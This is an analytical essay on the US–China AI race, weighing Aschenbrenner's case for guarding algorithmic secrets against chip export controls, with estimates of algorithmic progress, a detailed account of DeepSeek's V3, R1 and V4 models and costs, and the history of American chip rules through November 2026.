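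Ó hÉigeartaigh mainly fears that the story of a race will be self-fulfilling, because a Chinese government that believes the United States is racing for a decisive advantage has a reason to start racing too. There are some small signs that American language and policy affect what happens in China. At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, a Chinese participant told the American researcher Samm Sacks that the Action Plan's opening line had made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

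Jin and colleagues counted forks, the copies of a project that developers make to modify it, for software related to language models. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The difference was largest when Washington restricted access to advanced chips. This is a correlation, and Chinese support for open source began before the chip controls, so American policy can't be the whole explanation.

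They found that the reaction was a turn towards shared and efficient models rather than a sprint to AGI. Since then, Trump and Xi have agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, which might make a sprint less likely. But the Five-Year Plan included general AI in March 2026, after AI Plus had left it out in 2025. This could be the start of the change Ó hÉigeartaigh fears, or the planners may only have wanted to be comprehensive.

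## The argument that algorithmic secrets decide the race

If winning the race matters as much as some American officials say, it also matters what the American lead consists of. Leopold Aschenbrenner answered in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays, that it would soon consist mainly of unpublished training methods, and that the labs were letting those methods slip away. He published the series on June 4, 2024. In the chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, he calls the methods "literally the nation's most important national defense secrets". His argument has five premises:

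1. Better methods contribute about as much to AI progress as extra chips do. Each year they cut the compute needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold.
2. The leading labs have stopped publishing, and nearly all progress now happens inside them. If they keep their secrets, a few American labs will gain a lead worth 10 to 100 times as much compute.
3. Chips alone will not get China to AGI. Labs are running out of internet text to train on, so the next advances need new methods, such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training material that models generate).
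4. Those methods are easy to take. Thousands of people have access to the most important ones, and an employee could pass on many of them in a short conversation.
5. AI will soon do AI research itself, and from then on a lead of months could be decisive.

Aschenbrenner concludes that protecting methods matters far more than restricting chip exports, and that labs must secure their methods years before they need equally strong security for weights. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) argues that Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 depends on assumptions that need more scrutiny. That objection applies mostly to the last premise, since the others could hold even if AGI is decades away.

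Aschenbrenner's historical model is the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in Heidelberg, got it wrong, and had no published figure to check against. The German project turned to heavy water, a mistake that he thinks doomed it. So keeping one number secret can matter a great deal. But that secret lasted partly because the Germans didn't know there was anything to look for, whereas when an AI lab sells its newest model, every rival learns that a better method exists.

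### What a lead in methods is worth

Chips and methods can substitute for each other, so it is possible to put a rough value on a secret. Effective compute, E, is physical compute, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A:

E = C × A

Anson Ho uses this definition in the February 2026 Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A method that halves the computation needed therefore doubles A.

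Suppose that A grows by a factor g every year. A lab whose methods are m months ahead of a rival's then has an advantage of

g^(m/12)

With g = 3, a lead of six months is worth about 1.7 times as much compute, a year is worth 3 times and two years 9 times. The formula also works in reverse. Chinese labs have roughly a sixteenth of the compute of the top American labs, so to draw level through better methods alone they would need 3^(m/12) = 16, which gives

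m = 12 × ln 16 / ln 3 ≈ 30 months

They would have to be two and a half years ahead in know-how.

Aschenbrenner's own numbers fit the formula. Half an order of magnitude a year makes g about 3.2, so a tenfold advantage requires a two-year lead in secrets and a hundredfold advantage requires a four-year lead. He expected American labs to be "years ahead" by default, but the measured lead of six or seven months gives less than a twofold advantage.

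The formula also implies a limit on what China can gain by theft. Copying every American method would close the gap in A but leave C unchanged. If American methods are six months ahead, the total gap in effective compute is 16 times roughly 1.7, or about 28-fold, and perfect espionage would reduce it to 16-fold. In 2024 Aschenbrenner guessed that export controls made compute perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese labs, and thought China might well outbuild the United States in data centres. Secrets would be the main American advantage if he were right, but the chip gap is now much larger than the gap in methods.

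The American lead in methods may also be small. The Institute for Progress estimates that the gap between American and Chinese models is as small as it would be if Chinese labs had four times as many chips as they do. Even if distillation explains much of this, such a small gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that American labs already hold a large stock of methods that China lacks.

### Estimates of g

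The figure of three a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They compared hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year and about 22,000 over the whole period. After an update to the data, their 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 64.

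Ho has since pointed out that this work assumed every lab had equally good software at any given date, which he calls clearly false. That assumption is awkward in an estimate that people use to value secrets.

His own guess is now higher. Counting post-training, he puts software progress at around 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, though he says his answer might vary from day to day. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists, among other estimates, Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of running models, rather than training them, falls by a factor of about 3 a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

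The highest figure, 60× per year, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach each level of capability. This measures how little compute followers need to repeat what a leader has already done. A follower that learned from the leader's outputs will look very efficient by this measure, so the figure is weak evidence of what the leader's secrets are worth.

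### Methods that pay off only at large scale

To find out where the gains came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started with a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same score. Most of the changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements overlap, and someone who stole several of them would gain less than the separate figures suggest.

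They then trained the Transformer and the LSTM at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets gives an advantage of 352 times. Chinchilla rebalancing, which gives a model more training text for its size, multiplies the gain by 3.7 at that scale, and everything else they counted multiplies it by only 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1 times a year. The Transformer and Chinchilla rebalancing account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

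The evidence that some methods improve with scale seems good to me only at the small scales tested. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 calculations, and the 2023 compute budgets were over 100,000 times larger. Ho calls the extrapolation heroic. Gundlach and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning and everything after 2023, and took their figures for better data from other studies. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI looked for the same effect statistically and judged it negligible, though a fit to patchy public records could easily miss it.

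Training data may matter more than model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained small models on combinations of public model recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The best data and recipe together improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year. Patel and Han warn that many gains may appear only at larger scale, and they did not test synthetic data or post-training, where much recent progress has happened.

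The choice of g changes the value of a lead considerably:

| Source of g | g per year | Six months ahead | Two years ahead | Lead needed to offset a sixteenfold compute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast, small models | 1.57 | 1.3 times | 2.5 times | 74 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 1.4 times | 4.4 times | 45 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.7 times | 9 times | 30 months |
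| Epoch AI, Ho's guess | 10 | 3.2 times | 100 times | 14 months |

No row makes a six-month lead in methods worth as much as the present American lead in chips.

Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger modern Transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold. In a contest between states, the relevant baseline is whatever the rival already uses, and Chinese labs also use Transformers. Google researchers published the Transformer design in 2017, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws in 2022, so most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found came from ideas that anyone could read.

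If efficiency increases with scale, the formula becomes E = C × A(C), and a stolen method helps a lab less if it has fewer chips. For illustration, if a method's advantage grew with the cube root of compute, one that gave an American lab a 10-fold gain would give a lab with a sixteenth of the compute only about a 4-fold gain.

Scale-dependence also helps Aschenbrenner's case in one way, because a method that works only at scale looks unimpressive in a small test, and a lab without much compute may never discover that it works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. A list of failures could therefore be worth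 stealing even if it contained no breakthrough.

### How long a secret lasts

Rivals can often work out a method without stealing it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Working from limited public information, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, several labs followed within months, some using several times less training compute.

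Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) timed this process for SemiAnalysis in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* They chose benchmarks to suit each period of AI development and measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began it. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model. In the current period of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. These times are based on benchmark scores, so they don't show whether open models caught up through rediscovery, distillation or training aimed at the tests. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their composite.

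Other quick comparisons are less reliable. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted that in May Amodei had put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, and that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model, Kimi K3, that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. But Amodei's estimate was about hacking, where joint American and British tests found Kimi K3 well short of the frontier.

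These times allow a rough estimate of how much theft helps. A lab that stole a method on the day of its release would still need to train a new model, which *Keeping up with the GPTs* assumes takes about three months. If the lab would otherwise need 8.5 months, the theft saves it 5.5 months, which is equivalent to having about 1.65 times as much compute at g = 3 and about 2.9 times as much at g = 10. Stealing the method long before its release would save more time, which is a good reason to worry most about methods that no product has yet revealed.

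Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. Chinese labs had reasoning models within eight months, but as far as is known they rediscovered the methods themselves, and DeepSeek published its version. He was right that the methods would not stay exclusively American for long, but leaks were apparently not the reason.

He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that spies had fully penetrated the American labs and that China was getting nightly downloads of all their research. If Andreessen was right, the United States leads by six or seven months despite total theft, so secrets can't be sustaining its lead. Otherwise, secrecy may help sustain the lead, but public evidence can't show how much.

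Chinese labs also draw heavily on open research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 17 pretraining innovations in DeepSeek-V3, of which DeepSeek developed five. DeepSeek's true share may be lower, because developers tend to cite their own work.

Algorithmic secrets could last longer in future. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models innovation as a mixture of small refinements and large leaps. Anyone who can see the best existing solution can refine it, while everyone else needs a large leap to beat a solution they cannot see. This supports Aschenbrenner's expectation that the labs will diverge now that they have stopped publishing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) likewise allows that secret methods could make smaller developers catch up more slowly. In its model they still catch up in the long run unless shared progress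 stops completely, though they may do so too late to matter to a government that expects the race to end in a few years.

Governments could use the law to try to slow the spread of ideas. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that governments and developers may need to restrict publication of high-risk methods, and says that algorithmic secrets are probably a more neglected security problem than model weights. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) recommends against such restrictions except in a few very dangerous areas, because information about breakthroughs leaks quickly, rivals need only a little of it, and powers to classify ideas invite abuse.

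### Skill that is hard to copy

Aschenbrenner makes a distinction that weakens his claim about short conversations. He thinks many employees may know the basic idea behind a breakthrough, but probably only dozens at each lab need to know the key implementation details. This makes secrets easier to defend, since a company can watch dozens of people closely. It also means that most leaks would reveal the idea without the details.

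Training details matter even when they are public. Patel and Han worked from public recipes, yet their version of GPT-3 became unstable in training on one of the text collections. Their results depended heavily on hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training begins. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with an older training algorithm when the model processed more than 128 examples at a time, although other researchers have since found settings that nearly close the performance gap between that algorithm and its successor. Both groups were competent and ran into these problems on small models. A frontier training run can go wrong in many more ways, and each failure costs far more.

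Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which also suggests that stolen or published recipes don't work without further experiments. Some know-how is also specific to one company's combination of models, chips and software, so even a full copy would be of little use elsewhere.

This evidence doesn't measure tacit knowledge directly, but it suggests that stolen documents are worth less than the method they describe, and that hiring an experienced engineer might be worth more. Aschenbrenner cites quantitative trading firms as companies that keep secrets well, even though people in the business have told him that an hour's conversation could destroy a firm's advantage. But trading rules may be easier to pass on than the ability to train a large model.

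AI itself could weaken this protection. If models take over the judgement that engineers now supply, some tacit knowledge will end up in the weights, which a thief can copy as a file.

### If AI does the research

The best reply to these doubts is that they rely on past values of g. Aschenbrenner (2024) expects automated researchers to compress a decade of algorithmic progress, at least five orders of magnitude, into one year, which would make g at least 100,000. At g = 100,000, a one-month lead would be equivalent to having 2.6 times as much compute, and a six-month lead to having more than 300 times as much. A lead of less than three months would offset the sixteenfold chip gap. A method that a rival can rediscover in five months, a minor asset today, would be an enormous one in that year.

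Whether g can rise like this depends on the strength of the feedback loop behind the dominance doctrine, in which better models speed up the research that improves them. Cunningham and colleagues show that, in their model, the loop accelerates by itself when the product of three numbers is greater than one:

r × s × k > 1

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, s is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and k is the number of points gained each time efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7. They put r at about 1, because efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year, and k at about 6.5. The threshold for s is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point.

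They estimate s from a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported working four times as fast with Claude. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so s is ln 4 / 16, or about 9%. The product is about 0.6, too low for the loop to sustain itself. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would lower the product further, but they also think s is rising.

This conclusion, like the others, depends on the uncertain value of g. If g is 10 times a year, as Ho guesses, rather than 3, r rises to about 2.1 and the product to about 1.2, just over the threshold. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

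Ho still leans against a runaway acceleration because he expects compute to be a strong bottleneck, and he puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at roughly 15%. That chance is low, but governments routinely prepare for events that are less likely and have smaller consequences. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a different obstacle, a shortage of training data, and concludes that it would slow an acceleration without stopping it.

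Chips would matter alongside secrets even in Aschenbrenner's worst case, in which China steals the weights of an automated researcher just before the acceleration begins. China would still have to run the model, and a country with a sixteenth of the compute could run roughly a sixteenth as many copies. *Keeping up with the GPTs* similarly argues that companies with more compute can run more of the best AI researchers, which could widen their lead even if the chip gap stays the same.

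The methods that automated researchers find may also need large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better methods add nothing until T rises, so a thief short of chips could gain little from stealing them.

But they also suggest that the known methods may favour large scale because the companies that found them were scaling up and had little reason to look for others. Researchers with few chips have good reason to look for methods that need few, and Chinese labs have been in that position for years.

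## DeepSeek and what engineering can do with fewer chips

DeepSeek, which the Chinese trading firm High-Flyer spun off in July 2023, is the best-known lab to have worked under a chip shortage. It released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. It published the weights of both models, along with papers on how it trained them and what the final training cost, so outsiders can check much of its account.

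DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and found it comparable with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It built R1 to rival o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 American maths competition and o1 solved 79.2%. R1 and o1 also scored about the same on repairing real software (49.2% and 48.9%), but o1 did much better on one of the coding tests (61.7% to 53.3%) and on short factual questions (47.0% to 30.1%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

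### Where the savings came from

In a conventional, or dense, language model, every weight helps to process every token (a word or a piece of one). DeepSeek used a mixture of experts, which replaces part of a layer with many small networks, the experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. A typical V3 layer sends each token to eight of its 256 experts, plus one more that handles every token. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token, or about 5.5%. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, reports that training takes about 250 billion calculations per token. Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion weights, needs 2,448 billion. The drawback is that the chips must still hold all 671 billion weights and keep sending tokens to whichever chip holds the right expert.

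DeepSeek also saved memory. For each new token it writes, a language model refers back to all the earlier ones, so the chips store two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each one. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the conversation, and reading it often takes longer than the calculations. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, compresses the keys and values into one shorter list and stores only that. V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1. For a document of 100,000 tokens, that is about 7 gigabytes instead of 52.

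Much of V3's training used numbers stored in 8 bits rather than the usual 16, which halves the memory they need, but rounding errors can accumulate and spoil the training. To limit these errors, DeepSeek rounded the numbers in small blocks, each with its own scale, and did the sums at higher precision. In trials on models with 16 billion and 230 billion weights, the loss of accuracy was under 0.25%. Nvidia's chips already supported 8-bit training, but Zhao and colleagues knew of no earlier large open model that had used it.

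R1's main method, reinforcement learning, saved human effort more than calculation. DeepSeek gave V3's base model maths, coding and logic problems with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a simple program rewarded correct results in the right format and ignored the reasoning in between. The training algorithm then compared each answer's reward r with the others in its group:

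advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, while a penalty stops the model from changing too fast. The model went from solving 15.6% of competition problems to 77.9%, and its answers became much longer. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added about 800,000 worked examples and further rounds of training to produce R1.

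Few of these ideas were entirely new. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the mixture of experts to a Google translation model from 2020 and to Mixtral, a language model from January 2024, and concludes that V3 was not a sudden, unexpected advance. The savings were real, but anyone could copy them. By July 2026 NVIDIA was writing that pretraining at the frontier "has converged on" mixtures of experts. If a method cuts computation tenfold for every lab, a lab with 16 times as many chips keeps the same lead in effective compute.

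One part of V3's design does respond directly to American rules. Nvidia made the H800 for China by cutting the speed of the links between neighbouring chips from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, a handicap for a model that constantly passes tokens between chips. DeepSeek sorted the 256 experts into eight groups, put each group on one server of eight chips, and allowed a token to visit at most four servers. This halves the worst-case traffic over the slow network between servers. DeepSeek also designed a network for 16,384 chips but deployed just over 2,000, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints".

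### What the $5.6 million paid for

The widely cited cost figure for V3 is the number of chip-hours in the final training run multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek calculated R1's cost the same way in a supplement to the R1 paper, which *Nature* published later in 2025.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
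| V3 training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero, the first reasoning model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Worked examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

R1's $294,000 is in addition to the cost of V3, so the two together cost about $5.9 million. The $294,000 covers turning a strong model into a reasoning model once the method is known, so a lab without its own equivalent of V3 could not have made R1 for that amount.

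The V3 figure is believable for what it covers. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, at 250 billion calculations per token, takes about 3.7 × 10^24 calculations. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 390 trillion calculations per second for each chip. This is roughly a fifth of an H800's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so DeepSeek did not need hidden chips to finish the run in under two months.

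But DeepSeek said in the same report that the sum excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. The sum also leaves out salaries and failed attempts, and a rental price is a poor guide to the cash a company needs to buy chips and build a data centre. V3's post-training used an early model from the R1 series, whose development is apparently not in the total. Before training R1, DeepSeek tested the method on a smaller model using older A100 chips, and the R1 table omits those hours too.

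Renting 2,048 chips at $2 an hour each for a year would cost about $36 million. If DeepSeek divided its compute as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024, with a tenth going to final runs, the research behind V3 used about $50 million worth of compute. These are rough guesses, but a total in the tens of millions seems much more likely than one near $6 million. The $6 million figure can fairly be compared with the cost of another lab's final run, but it was misleading when people compared it with American companies' whole budgets.

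### The reaction and the later rankings

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in American stock market history. Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", according to 80,000 Hours, after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Labs mostly used the savings from cheaper training to train larger models and serve more users, rather than to buy fewer chips, which would have justified the sell-off. Nvidia now advertises its newest systems by how fast they can pretrain V3.

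Nvidia took the engineering seriously from the start. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called R1 "an excellent innovation" on an earnings call that February. The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek for tech advice* reports a claim by Lee Kai-fu, the founder of the AI company 01.AI and a former president of Google China, that Huang also visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers for technical advice. DeepSeek had suggested in the V3 report that chipmakers add separate hardware for communication, because on the H800 it had to divert part of each processor from calculation to moving data.

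DeepSeek has not since caught up with the frontier. The Progress Index put R1 130 days behind, and CAISI later put V4 Pro about eight months behind. The two measurements used different tests and methods, so they don't prove that DeepSeek fell further behind, but they don't show that it gained ground either. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek itself estimated that V4 Pro was three to six months behind on reasoning tests, and rated it about level with its Chinese rivals Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on tasks for AI agents. By the summer of 2026, newer models from Moonshot and Z.ai had drawn most of the attention, and DeepSeek stood out mainly for its prices.

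### V4 and the move to Huawei chips

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in 2026 in two sizes. Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion per token, while Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. DeepSeek trained both to handle a million tokens at once, enough for several long books. V4 shrinks its cache of keys and values by merging the entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers use only the most relevant merged entries, and others compress the cache much further and use all of it. At a million tokens, Pro needs 27% of the calculation per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2, its predecessor, needed. Flash needs 10% of the calculation and 7% of the cache.

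Training V4 Pro still took more compute than training V3. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to tokens times active weights, so V4 Pro's 33 trillion tokens and 49 billion active weights imply about three times as much compute as V3 needed. DeepSeek used its better methods to build a bigger model, much as a richer lab would have done.

The savings are clearest in the cost of running the models. *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported in August that V4 Flash cost less than a hundredth as much to run on benchmark tests as Claude Fable 5. V4.1 Flash, released in the autumn, needs much less fast memory. But *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* (Ferreira, 2026) found that it invents facts more often than its proprietary competitors and that frontier models remain far more capable. The low price also depends on using DeepSeek's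 own service. *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* (Downing, 2026) reports that a company paid $13,200 a month to run a DeepSeek model on rented chips, which was twice its bill for Claude. The company could not match DeepSeek's list price, probably because it had too few users to keep the chips busy.

Meanwhile, DeepSeek was preparing to do without Nvidia's chips. In September 2025 it released V3.2-Exp with same-day support for Huawei's chips, and the Chinese chipmakers Cambricon and Hygon quickly added their own support, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek's new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN* (2025). *SLAI T-Rex* (July 2026) covers post-training of the V4 models on a Huawei system. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software that runs its models on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. *Domestic computing shares rise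 as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, in the state-run Global Times, adds that these chips already handle heavy traffic for V4.1 Flash.

This work gives an unusually clean measure of what know-how is worth, because the chip stayed the same while the software improved. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that output per chip rose 2.75-fold, from 2,469 tokens a second to about 6,800. The Ascend has only 17% of the peak 8-bit calculating speed of Nvidia's GB200 but now generates text about 30% as fast. Generating text depends mostly on the links between chips and on how quickly a chip can read its memory, which the Ascend does at half the GB200's speed. Reading the user's prompt depends more on calculation, and there the Ascend is still about three times slower. Pretraining depends mostly on calculation, so the software does much less to close the gap there. The numbers are DeepSeek's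 own, but the code is public, so others can test them.

### American chip controls since 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as an H100 but had slower links between chips, keeping it just within the limits. On October 17, 2023, BIS banned sales of the H800 to China too. BIS said both sets of rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which were legal to sell to China for about a year, so V3 is also evidence that the first rules were loose.

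Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that in December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. This hit Huawei hard. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16% of the AI chips Huawei produced in 2026 used Chinese-made memory, and that the rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

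Policy on sales has been much less steady. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit the 2023 limits. In April 2025 Washington began requiring a licence for it, which left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock, but relented that summer. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, which made sales of the more powerful H200 possible. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments to China at half the volume sold to US customers and require buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. Beijing then told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying, to protect domestic chipmakers. Chinese firms turned to Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards that fall just under the limits, and bought more than a million in 2026.

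Other chips arrived illegally. Smugglers in one network replaced the Nvidia labels on top AI chips with those of an invented brand. The network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. In 2026 the Justice Department charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, with helping to send servers containing advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. He has pleaded not guilty. Enforcement can work when a transit country cooperates. After Washington threatened to restrict Malaysia's supply, Malaysia began to require export permits for AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

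Renting chips was easier than smuggling them, and for years it was legal. The American company Oracle rents top chips to Tencent, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway. Most of the rented capacity, though, is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with training data on hard drives, 15 to a suitcase, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

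Moonshot's Kimi K3 made these arrangements a political issue. After its release in the summer of 2026, a White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand. The Straits Times reports that the Chinese government disputed this and that Moonshot had not responded. No public evidence has settled the matter. If the accusation is true, Kimi K3 came close to the frontier partly because of hardware that the controls were meant to keep from China.

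### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

On November 19, 2026, BIS brought overseas data centres under the controls. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the centre will give a company with headquarters in China, or with a Chinese parent, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s or H200s.

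The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. A data centre that starts renting more than the limit to a Chinese company needs permission, and one that was already doing so must get it by February 17, 2027. Data centres that share workloads count as one site, and using intermediaries does not avoid the limit. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if a data centre refuses to disclose its customers, the supplier must assume the worst. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a licence too. Systems that only recommend products or posts, like those used by online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

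BIS used the same rule to rescind the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule divided countries into tiers and, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), controlled exports of model weights.

The new rule may face a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also backed a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The agency's announcement says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, which the law firm reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.

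DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s, so the run used nearly three times as many chips as the limit allows. A lab that rented 750 H800s could still repeat V3's final run in about five months, though a run three times as large, like V4 Pro's, would take more than a year. R1's reinforcement learning used 512 chips, which is under the limit. A company could apparently also rent just under the limit at several unconnected sites. The rule should therefore hurt large pretraining runs much more than experiments and post-training, which take a growing share of labs' compute.

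### Whether scarcity taught efficiency

Many people believe that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become efficient. The routing scheme in V3 is good evidence for this, since DeepSeek would have had little reason to invent it for chips with fast links. Jin and colleagues find that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted, relative to American research, towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models and running them with less computation. They describe this as an association, and ChatGPT's release that November also raised interest worldwide in running language models efficiently.

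Other explanations fit DeepSeek about as well. Lee Kai-fu credits its low costs to High-Flyer, whose engineers had long experience scheduling work and managing memory on expensive chips. He estimates that DeepSeek's models are about 10% less capable than the best American ones at 5 to 10% of the cost. Zhao and colleagues note that clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips are too expensive for small companies in any country. DeepSeek would probably have been frugal even without the controls, though perhaps in different ways.

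It is harder to tell how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from efficiency and how much from undeclared chips. The evidence for DeepSeek's efficiency is fairly strong, since anyone can run its models and count the calculations, and the chip-hours it reported for V3 are consistent with the work done. This explains how V3's final training run was possible, but not how many chips DeepSeek used to develop its methods. American officials also accuse DeepSeek, among others, of training on American models' answers, which Beijing denies. The case for efficiency is weaker for Moonshot and Alibaba. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA (2026) that both rely more heavily than other Chinese developers on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

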